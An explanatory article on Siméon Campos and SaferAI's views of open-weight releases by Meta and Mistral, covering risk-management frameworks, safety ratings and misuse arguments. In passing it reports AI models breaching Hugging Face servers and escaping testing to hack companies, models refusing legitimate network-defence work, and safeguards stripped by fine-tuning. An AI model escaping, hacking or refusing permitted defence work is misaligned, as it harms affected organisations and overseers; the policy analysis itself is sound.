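# Siméon Campos on open-weight AI models and the releases of Meta and Mistral

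## Who Siméon Campos is and what releasing model weights means

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management for advanced AI, which covers how developers should identify severe risks, measure them and keep them at an acceptable level. Some of the companies that SaferAI studies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Two of the best known are Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and Mistral, a start-up in Paris. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the company's help.

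Campos came to AI policy from the technical side. In 2021 he worked for a year on a start-up that built products with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to the Foresight Institute's short biography *Simeon Campos*. He also co-founded EffiSciences, a French organisation that tries to steer research towards socially useful problems and has trained hundreds of students in AI safety. With SaferAI he turned to the rules developers might have to follow. He is a technical expert at ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, and at CEN-CENELEC, their European counterpart, which the European Commission asked to draft technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Under his direction, SaferAI also began publishing ratings of how well AI companies manage risk.

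Campos no longer appears to run SaferAI. In August 2025 he still described himself as running it, and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, the list of names under an appeal for international limits on AI, lists him as founder and executive director, with Henry Papadatos as managing director. The OECD's *Siméon Campos*, an undated author profile, now gives his title as "Founder and Board Member". The rest of its text is almost identical to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a profile posted by the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025 that calls him chief executive, so the change of title looks deliberate. The only date for a handover comes from a weak source, Stackforce's recruitment profile *Henry Papadatos*, which says Papadatos took over as executive director in November 2025. SaferAI's publications up to that autumn came out while Campos led it, but later ones may not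 reflect his view.

### Weights, servers and downloads

A language model's software turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. The code that does the arithmetic is fairly short, and much of it is public. Most of the expense goes into producing the weights. Mistral's largest model, Large 4, has a trillion of them, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors.

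OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. A user sends a question to those servers, which run the model and send back only the answer. Programmers also reach the model through those servers, using an interface called an API. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights and runs the model on a machine they choose.

That machine can be modest. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, only 42 billion of them active at a time, running on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, so it fits in their combined memory. A person using it there doesn't have to send anything through Meta. Many users will instead rent computing power from a company that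 hosts the model, and the host can keep logs and close accounts. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another or run the model at home.

The two kinds of release leave the developer with very different powers afterwards:

| Action | Access through the developer's servers | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can log and screen requests | The developer sees only the use that passes through its own service |
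| Patch a flaw | A fix can reach every user at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can remove its own download link, but other copies remain |
| Ban a user | The developer can close the account | The developer can invoke the licence, if it learns who the user is |
| Keep safeguards in place | Users can try to talk the model round, but cannot edit it | Anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain the model to drop its refusals |

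Events in the summer of 2026 showed several of these powers in use. In June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, uses the episode as a selling point. He told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". This appeals to banks and manufacturers that fear losing a supplier, but it also means that no one can cut off access to a model that turns out to be dangerous.

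Server-side safeguards also have drawbacks. In July, after closed OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, during testing, the site's staff turned to Anthropic's models, which are also closed, for help with the response. The models refused much of the work, apparently because defending a network looks a lot like attacking one, and the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Keeping weights on a server gives a developer the means to control a model but doesn't guarantee that the developer will use them well.

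### Why "open-weight" is not the same as "open source"

Companies often call a downloadable model "open source". In ordinary software, the term means that anyone can read, change and redistribute a program's source code. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and a proper account of the training data, because without them nobody outside the company can rebuild the model or check what went into it.

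Meta's Llama models fall well short of this. The European Open Source AI Index, which judges models on 14 dimensions of openness, found that Meta supplied scripts for running Llama but none of its source code, and described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Users had to complete a consent form even to get the weights. The index records that anyone can download the weights of Mistral Large 3, a later model, under Apache 2, a standard permissive licence, but it records no information on the data used in the main phase of training.

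The missing code and data make little difference to misuse risk, the chance that people use a model to cause serious harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack only needs to run the model, and the weights are enough for that. Outside researchers are affected more, because without the code and data it is harder to trace where a dangerous ability came from.

### The releases by Meta and Mistral

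Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for the weights, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download files directly from one another. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. With Llama 2, in July 2023, the company published the weights itself and allowed most businesses to use them, though firms with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. A year later it released Llama 3.1 405B, named for its 405 billion weights. It performed close to the best closed models at the time, which made it a frontier model that anyone with enough hardware could run and modify.

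In April 2023, Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta to found Mistral. That September it published Mistral 7B, a small model with seven billion weights, with very little material on safety. Users soon found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to provide. Mensch responded to the criticism in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), saying, "It was not a mistake." He compared a model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and argued that responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker". He saw Mistral's duty as giving application developers tools for adding guardrails.

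This division of labour makes sense where a business builds a chatbot on the model and answers to its customers. But a person who downloads the weights to misuse them is their own application maker and has no reason to install a guardrail. It is doubtful that this mattered much for Mistral 7B, because a model of that size had limited abilities and bomb-making instructions were already available elsewhere, but the problem becomes more important as models improve.

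Mistral's next release, Mixtral 8x7B, was just as informal. The company posted a bare download link on social media on 8 December 2023 and published a written announcement three days later. Mistral did not release the weights of every model it made. It offered the first Mistral Large, in February 2024, only through servers. The NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed open-weight models under President Biden, named Meta and Mistral among the developers that publish weights, "though not always their most advanced models".

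By October 2026 Mistral was releasing models more carefully. It opened Large 4 as a preview on 6 October and, as Franzen reported, planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights under its own licence. It published the weights on 29 October and reported that, across three sets of test prompts, the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests related to cyberattacks, against 87% for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's leading model. This approach was very different from Mensch's position in 2023. But the refusal rate applies to the model as Mistral released it, and a user can lower it by retraining the weights. Most of the safety work on an open-weight model has to happen in testing before release, because so little can be corrected later.

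### Where things stand in late 2026

Meta has moved in the other direction. Open weights had set it apart from its American rivals for three years, as Fortune (2026) noted in August. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, but did not release the weights; few people could use the model outside Meta's own products, Fortune (2026) reported at the time. Meta returned to open weights in August with Glimmer, a much smaller model derived from Muse Spark. When version 1.3 of Muse Spark appeared in early September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

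On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open under a licence with limited commercial terms, but it keeps its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but it has a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Meta states that Muse Spark Open had extra safety training because of the open release and met the framework's thresholds. It put detailed results in a document accompanying the model and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so it released the weights before outsiders could read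 its complete case for doing so.

Meta and Mistral helped create the field of open-weight models, but the strongest ones are now mostly Chinese: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models. Mistral's Large 4 has caught up with them in programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral reports 41% for Large 4, 40% for GLM-5.3 and only 6% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. In cybersecurity, Mistral's own chart of an independent index for finding and repairing software flaws puts Large 4 at 51%, behind two Chinese models at 56% and 57%, although Stock described it as the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular". The best closed models are still ahead, with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scoring 60.9% on Terminal-Bench, according to Nolan. Meta or Mistral could therefore no longer keep comparable abilities out of circulation by holding back a model, at least in coding.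 This affects marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools.

### The record of Campos's views

Campos has made no single statement covering open-weight models and the Meta and Mistral releases. The record consists of essays, talks, interviews and online posts, along with what SaferAI published while he led it. Some of it is too early to help much. The Inside View's podcast interview *Simeon Campos on Short Timelines, AI Governance and AI Alignment Field Building* dates from October 2022, four months before the first LLaMA. He later started a newsletter, *Navigating AI Risk*, whose first post was about slowing down AI.

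The more useful material begins in 2023, when he wrote about what he thinks risk management should require of a developer. One essay from that July, *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, appeared on the OECD's website. In another podcast interview, the Foresight Institute's *Siméon Campos*, he said that safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could prevent a catastrophe and also make an exceptionally good future possible. So he is concerned about risk but does not object to advanced AI as such. He took part in a round table at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2024, and *TIME*, *Euractiv* and *Le Monde* have featured him.

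Campos has made only a few scattered remarks directly about open weights. SaferAI's ratings provide more information about Meta and Mistral, but they assess a company's risk management as a whole, so a low score alone doesn't show that SaferAI objects to the company publishing weights. For most of the releases described above, his opinion can only be inferred from his general criteria, and he may not have reached the same conclusion.

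## His 2023 essay on risk management and what it implies for open weights

On 25 October 2023, about a month after Mistral released its first model, Campos published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He also posted it as simeon_c on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The essay criticised Anthropic, which had recently adopted a "responsible scaling policy", and ARC Evals, the American testing group that promoted the idea. Under such a policy, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises stronger protections, or a pause, if tests find them.

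In the essay, Campos describes a test that he wants every developer of dangerous AI to pass, and part of his argument concerns what might happen if someone stole a model's weights. He does not discuss open weights, and he mentions Meta and Mistral in only one sentence.

### What a developer has to show

For Campos, risk management means demonstrating that risks are below an acceptable level. The burden of doing so falls on the developer: "Saying 'we don't know' is a failure." He compares a nuclear power plant with GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Engineers can show that a plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large catastrophe because they know how it works and how it can fail. Nobody could show this for a large language model, he argues, because even its makers don't understand why it works.

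Campos points to existing warning signs to answer the objection that whoever claims there is a danger must prove it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users even after months of testing, and no company could reliably prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned after the Challenger disaster that a fault may cause a catastrophe even if it has not caused one before.

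The procedure he recommends comes from other hazardous industries and has six steps:

1. Set a risk threshold, a level of likelihood and severity above which the developer will not accept a risk. One of his examples is a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humans.
2. Identify the risks systematically. The engineers at Chernobyl, he notes, did not think that the accident they had was possible.
3. Assess how likely and how severe each risk is. Where there are no accident statistics, experts can make forecasts, as they did for nuclear plants in the 1970s.
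4. Treat the risks until they fall below the threshold, for instance by narrowing what the system can do or adding oversight.
5. Monitor them while the project runs. Campos puts most tests of a model's abilities here and says they can't replace the assessment.
6. Report the results to the people who bear the risk, including how large it is and what benefits it is supposed to bring.

His main complaint is that responsible scaling policies skip the first step. Anthropic's ASL-3 category covered models that might have some ability to help with biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that such a model was "unlikely" to be able to survive by itself in the outside world. Campos asked whether this meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate a probability below 1 in 1,000.

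This standard is so severe that, strictly applied, it could stop closed frontier models as well as open ones, and Campos seems to accept that. Forecasters and safety researchers he had asked put the yearly chance of an ASL-3 model causing human extinction at several percent, and as high as 5%. They were all people around him, so the figures mostly show how worried his own circle was. The developer of a small open model could still meet the standard by showing that the model isn't capable enough to do much harm, which was probably true of Mistral 7B.

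One commenter agreed with Campos that the existing policies were inadequate but thought he had missed the real disagreement, which was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier later. Campos kept his view. About a year later, he wrote in *All of simeon_c's Comments + Replies* that he was "still essentially operating on it" and complained that the second version of Anthropic's policy was worse and less specific than the first.

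### Stolen weights and published weights

Campos proposes that an independent body pick a panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate the dangers of an ASL-3 model. They would first estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals it. They would then estimate how likely it is, after such a theft, that the weights leak or that someone uses them to build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks with large-scale effects. Campos also says that Anthropic's planned protections left Russia and China a significant chance of stealing the weights, and that one could then only hope those countries would keep them secure and not do too much damage.

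These questions can be chained into a simple product:

yearly risk by this route = P(theft) × P(leak, given theft) × P(catastrophic misuse, given a leak)

A company's security team works to lower the first two terms. Publishing the weights effectively sets both to 1, because anyone, including all five governments, can download the model. Only the third term can then keep the risk down. Campos asked his questions about a closed model and did not extend them to a public release.

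The formula leaves out misuse through a company's own servers, which Campos does not regard as a solved problem. In one comment, writing as simeon_c, he suggests judging a company's monitoring by the average time it takes to close an abusive account. If it takes more than a day, he thinks there is little chance of stopping governments from most kinds of misuse that don't require large scale. Closed access therefore reduces risk only if the company watches its users closely and acts quickly.

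Publishing a model's weights also makes some of his six steps harder. He points out that a model becomes considerably riskier if it has a coding terminal, internet access or the ability to start other AI systems. A company running a model on its own servers can restrict these, but anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to anything they like, so the developer would have to assess all the likely set-ups before release.

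### The misuse and irreversibility arguments

Like the essay, Campos's interviews don't give his view on open weights. The published summary of Foresight Institute's *Governing AI for Good* covers language models and AI governance but not open weights. Still, his stated views support two arguments about publishing weights if combined with some premises he did not state.

The argument from misuse runs as follows:

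1. A sufficiently capable model could help people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. (Campos, on ASL-3 models.)
2. If the weights reach the wrong people, they may use them in these ways. (Campos, on theft.)
3. Publication makes the weights available to those people. (Inference.)
4. A developer should therefore publish a capable model only after showing that the misuse risk is below a stated threshold, even if users remove the safeguards. (Inference.)

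The argument from irreversibility has a different starting point:

1. A developer must keep monitoring risks and treating them until they are acceptable. (Campos.)
2. Complex systems fail in ways that their makers didn't foresee. (Campos, on nuclear accidents.)
3. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer can't treat a risk it discovers later in copies that other people hold. (Inference from his steps. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission on EU policy, makes the point about recall directly.)
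4. The case for safety should therefore be stronger before an open release than before a closed one. (Inference.)

Misuse may not have been Campos's greatest concern. In an undated comment on another forum, simeon_c wrote that he was "personally more worried about accidents" and thought that solving accidents would also solve misuse until someone builds artificial general intelligence. He also worried that governments focused on misuse, fearing what a rival would do with advanced AI, would have a reason to race to build it first. In April 2023 he published a post called *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk).

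This complicates the case against publishing weights, because open models help researchers study accidents. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights reduce the risk of an AI takeover by letting people outside the companies retrain models freely and examine their internal workings. It also argues that releasing them could cause many deaths. At the level of capability it considers, the ordinary benefits of openness would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1%, compared with a closed release of the same model, to make up for the expected harm from misuse, and the essay doubts that they are so large. Someone with Campos's priorities would have to weigh that harm against the gain in safety research, and it isn't obvious which is greater.

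### How well safeguards last

The misuse argument would be much weaker if developers could build refusals into the weights that nobody could remove, but they are a long way from doing so. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had retrained to have no safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated".

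Casper reports that selecting the training data carefully, for example by leaving out dangerous material, makes a model about ten times more resistant to tampering. But the best current techniques withstand only a few dozen to perhaps a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step is a small adjustment to the weights, and an attacker can keep going. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* likewise found that removing a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money.

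People already take advantage of this. Casper says that offenders who generate sexual images of children prefer open models because the models run on the offenders' own devices, where there are few opportunities for moderation. This harm is serious, but we can't infer from it how likely a mass-casualty attack is. To assess that likelihood, a developer following Campos's procedure would need to estimate what a competent attacker could do with the model after removing its refusals.

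### A worked example and the marginal-risk objection

This example uses invented numbers to show how much irreversibility could matter. Suppose a model carries a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse for each year it is available, whether on a server or as a download. If the company withdraws it from its servers after six months, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^0.5, or about 0.5%. If downloaded copies circulate for five years, the risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. The risk is almost ten times higher only because the model is available for longer. In practice the ratio could be much smaller, since companies often keep closed models running for more than six months and defences against an old model should improve.

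The marginal-risk objection is that a new release may change very little. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model is already public, so the world faces the 4.9% risk anyway, and the new model is slightly easier to use, which raises the yearly chance from 1% to 1.1% while it is available. Publishing the new model would raise the five-year total to about 5.4%, an addition of 0.5 percentage points. Offering it on a server for six months would add about 0.05 points. The gap between the two choices is then about 0.4 points, compared with 4.4 when no equal model existed. If the new model gives attackers nothing extra, the gap disappears.

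By 2026 this was a strong objection. In July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shown that open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with closed frontier ones. Even where open models trail, Casper puts the delay at only a few months. A company that publishes six months before an equal rival would be responsible for about 0.5% in the example, instead of the full 4.9%. Developers can also test the claim before release, as OpenAI did when it compared its gpt-oss models with ones already available.

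But every developer can make the same calculation. If ten companies each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance, it doubles from 1% to 2%, even though each company added little. The objection also doesn't apply to the first company to publish a model at a new level of ability.

Campos does not discuss marginal risk in the essay, meaning the harm people could do with a model that they couldn't do without it. He tells developers to list the risks "incurred by your project", which could mean only that harm or all the harm people might do with the model. His sample thresholds are absolute levels of risk, which suggests that he would not excuse a dangerous release merely because someone else had already released a similar model, but he doesn't say so.

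He came closer to the subject in an exchange about China, where he guessed, as simeon_c, that Chinese developers would advance at less than half the speed if they lost access to American companies' secrets and had to push the frontier themselves. Campos was asking about secrets, but another user brought up Meta's Llama models, replying that it was hard to say where the Chinese developers would be without them. If Llama did help them, Meta's earlier releases contributed to the supply of strong Chinese models that now makes each further release look less risky.

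### The white knight clause

The essay mentions Meta and Mistral in only one sentence, as part of an attack on what Campos calls the "white knight clause". ARC Evals had suggested that a company could continue dangerous development if it believed that less careful rivals posed a greater risk, provided it justified the decision to its board, its employees and the state. Anthropic adopted a weaker version of this exception. Campos thinks the exception makes the commitments worthless because no company sees itself as the bad one.

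Campos writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all say they need to be at the frontier to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. "Meta and Mistral would argue that it's key to democratize AI" to keep power from becoming centralised. (He wrote "to not prevent power centralization", evidently a slip.) He accepts that some companies are safer than others, but objects to any company deciding on society's behalf that an increase in catastrophic risk is acceptable. He raises this objection against three closed developers in the same passage, so it can't be read as a judgement that openness is worse.

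He was also predicting what the two companies would say, without quoting either. Arthur Mensch's best-known argument that autumn was that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves (quoted in Willison, 2023). Both companies later talked a good deal about competition. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, reported that Mensch saw openness as a way to compete with China's DeepSeek. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for American open-source models to be the best in the world and for the removal of hurdles in their way, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). The competition argument is closer to the original white knight clause, with Chinese developers as the rivals who justify going ahead.

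### Whether closed control is the greater danger

A self-interested argument can still be right. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay published by fast.ai, warns that restricting open models would leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train it or ruthless enough to steal it. It says these groups could become more powerful than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, while the owner of a closed one can change the terms at any time.

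Campos shares at least part of this worry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had proposed a coalition that would coordinate the building of several advanced systems. Commenting as simeon_c, Campos said he liked the idea because it reduced the concentration of power, which he saw as the main drawback of a single project. It is less clear how far open weights reduce that danger. They let people keep the model they have, but users still depend on a few companies to train and publish the next one, and Meta now keeps its best model closed.

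The largest public statement of the case for openness was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter published on 24 July 2026. Microsoft organised it, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argued that closed models are "not inherently safe", since people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may be unable to detect their failures. They also argued that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, and that open weights let a wide community examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

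The first of these claims is correct. The July breach of Hugging Face was one example, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Campos would probably agree, since his essay criticizes a closed developer. But the incidents don't show that publishing the same models would have been safer, and publishing them would have let many more people direct them at targets.

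The claim about outside scrutiny is only partly convincing. Finding a flaw can improve the next model and help honest users of the current one, but hostile users can keep the old copy. Developers can also get some of the benefit earlier by giving outsiders access before publishing the weights, as Mistral did with Large 4.

Wide access is more clearly useful for defence. The programmer who blogs as antirez points out that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss bugs they could otherwise find if they are outside the AI companies' security programmes, while attackers can train open-weight models for their own purposes. But he also thinks that once models become dangerous, no company should decide alone whether its own model is safe enough, and he wants an international body involved. In 2023, Campos had already reached much the same conclusion about companies.

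Anthropic did not sign the July letter. In a reply three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and powerful models in the hands of authoritarian governments, but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. All the parties had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Artzi (2026) complained that week in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on every side had taken over the debate. Campos has been just as suspicious of Anthropic's motives, objecting in one comment to people who were confident that "this time they're really the good guys".

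## SaferAI's ratings of Meta and Mistral

In October 2024, a year after his essay, Campos's organisation SaferAI published its first ratings of AI companies, covering Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Campos said the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments made such assessments themselves (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

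### The first ratings, October 2024

SaferAI's researchers looked at each company's red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), its threat modelling (working out how someone could cause harm with the model), and what it did to reduce the risks. They did no red teaming themselves. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI 0.

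Meta's exact score was 14%, or 0.7 out of 5, TIME reported the following July. Neither article gives a number for Mistral. Chow gives a reason only for xAI's rating. According to Campos, xAI had published almost nothing about risk management. A lack of documentation probably lowered Mistral's score too, since it had released its early models with very little material on safety. Meta had no safety framework yet and published its first in February 2025.

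Chow gives no indication that SaferAI took points off for publishing weights. Openness could still have lowered a score indirectly, because a company has fewer ways to reduce risk after it releases a model's weights.

### SaferAI's model of good risk management

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, February 2025) set out in full what SaferAI expected of a developer. It turned the steps of the 2023 essay into a system of paired limits. The developer first sets a risk threshold, called a "risk tolerance", then chooses a trigger, usually a level of capability, and works out how strong its protections must be once a model reaches that trigger.

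They illustrate this with invented numbers. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the developer must keep the weights at "security level 3" so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. A developer that can't reach the required level must halt development until it can.

The framework separates protecting the weights from protecting the model in use. Campos and colleagues call the first "containment" and measure it by how easily various attackers could steal the model. Containment includes isolating the machines that store the weights and guarding against disloyal staff. Protections in use include safety training, filters on API inputs and outputs, and checks on customers' identities. A developer might measure these by counting jailbroken API conversations each month, and after launch it can search its API logs for real incidents.

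Most of these measures only work if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Campos and his co-authors write that the risk threshold, the trigger and the required protection depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. They do not discuss open release, but their reasoning implies a limit on it. Publishing the weights removes containment, so if the risk threshold is also fixed, the developer can only adjust the model's capability, and can publish only models that are safe without containment. Under the Cybench rule, it could publish a model that scores 50% but not one that scores 65%.

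### How Meta overtook Google DeepMind

For the second ratings, in July 2025, SaferAI judged the companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if its measures were exemplary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) derives its 65 criteria from the February paper, whose six authors included Campos. A third edition of the ratings, in December 2025, covered twelve companies.

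| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 ("moderate") | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% ("very weak") | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 | 18% | 16% |
| Mistral | "very weak" | no score | no score |

Meta's rise from 14% to 22% partly reflects a change in what SaferAI counted. The first edition covered everything a company had made public, including research papers and the documents that accompany models. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI later assessed only safety frameworks, because these are formal commitments and because large companies publish more of the other material. The change favoured Meta, which now had a framework, over Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in 2024. Campos told TIME that Google did some good safety research but made few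 solid commitments. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". Google DeepMind replied that the ratings left out many of its safety efforts.

Two tables from the Future of Life Institute, a separate Californian non-profit, probably give more detail on the July marks. *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) list scores under criteria and weights that closely match SaferAI's, though they do not credit SaferAI. Meta got 69% for risk modelling, compared with 25% for Google DeepMind. Meta got 90%, compared with Google DeepMind's 10%, both for describing the outcomes it would not accept and for promising to halt development if its protections fell short.

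The December edition gives similar reasons. Meta's framework describes specific disasters, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended company network entirely without human help, and the abilities a model would need to cause them. Google DeepMind's wording was looser. For example, it wrote that it "may" update its safety arguments "if deemed necessary". But Google DeepMind scored higher on the protections themselves, with 27% to Meta's 20%.

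Meta led Mistral by only one percentage point, and a lower mark on one criterion would have erased that lead. The criterion on publishing risk models counts for 4% of the total score, and Meta got 50% on it. The next mark down, 25%, would have lowered Meta's total by one point. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about such marks, and they note that on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind got 20% and Meta only 5%. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

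A high score would not prove that a company was safe. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, but can't tell whether the company chose a sensible limit or will keep the commitment. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual safety document.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

The December edition comes closer than Campos's essay to answering the marginal-risk objection. Meta commits to stopping development if it can't reduce a severe risk, but only where the model would "uniquely enable" one of its disaster scenarios. If a rival had already published an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable the scenario.

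Stelling and colleagues count this against Meta. They want a company to show that its protections keep risk below its own threshold, whatever level of risk other companies accept. If companies measure themselves against each other, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to lower theirs. In their notes on Google DeepMind, they write that a marginal-risk clause "detracts from the spirit of risk management". They also report a counter-argument from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that fixed limits could put careful companies at a disadvantage when rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

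As a co-author, Campos presumably agrees that marginal risk is a poor basis for a company's limits. But the passage concerns safety frameworks in general and does not apply this objection to publishing weights. Someone could share the objection and still think that a particular open release adds too little risk to be worth preventing.

### Why Mistral has no later score

Mistral, like Meta, had promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that had not published one. SaferAI now rated only frameworks, so it had nothing from Mistral to rate.

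This method favors companies that publish no framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer, wrote a framework that SaferAI found thin and came last with 8%, while Mistral received no score. In 2024, when SaferAI counted all public documents, xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing. Mistral's release of open weights doesn't explain its missing score, since Meta also released weights but wrote a framework.

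### Mistral's objection to scorecards

Mistral's low score in July 2026 came from the Future of Life Institute, not SaferAI. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Mistral 0.33, an F and the lowest result of nine companies. Meta got 1.32, a D+, and Anthropic led with 2.66, a C+. The index is much broader than SaferAI's ratings, with grades for current harms and existential safety as well as safety frameworks. The two may overlap on frameworks, since the institute's 2025 tables used criteria very close to SaferAI's. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers scored 37 indicators. They also found that Meta was one of four companies that had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, so SaferAI's praise for Meta's promise may be out of date.

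Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. It said of its models that customers "decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. Mensch argued similarly in 2023, placing responsibility on the application maker. Mistral added that it was risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models under independent scrutiny were the check on that risk.

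The ranking gives the complaint some support, because the top three companies all keep their best models closed. But openness can't explain why Mistral came last, since Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish weights and scored 0.88 and 0.47. Mistral was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, and those four ranked lowest. Answering may have helped the others, or companies that do more about safety may be more willing to answer. Axios points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of AI with serious concerns about advanced systems, and that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk.

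The objection is even weaker against SaferAI. None of its 65 criteria mentions open release, though some are harder to meet for a company that publishes weights. Under the December weightings, securing the weights and protecting the model in use account for about 12 of the 100 points, and checking that protections still work accounts for another 5. A company that scored zero on all of these could still get about 83.

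Meta lost more than that on governance alone, about 21 of the 25 points. It scored 0% for internal audit, for a board risk committee and for whistleblower procedures, all of which a company can have whether or not it publishes weights. It even scored 75% on one criterion about securing weights, for setting out how tightly it would guard models at each level of danger, with access to the most dangerous ones limited to a few experts. A developer can earn such points by explaining which models it will not release.

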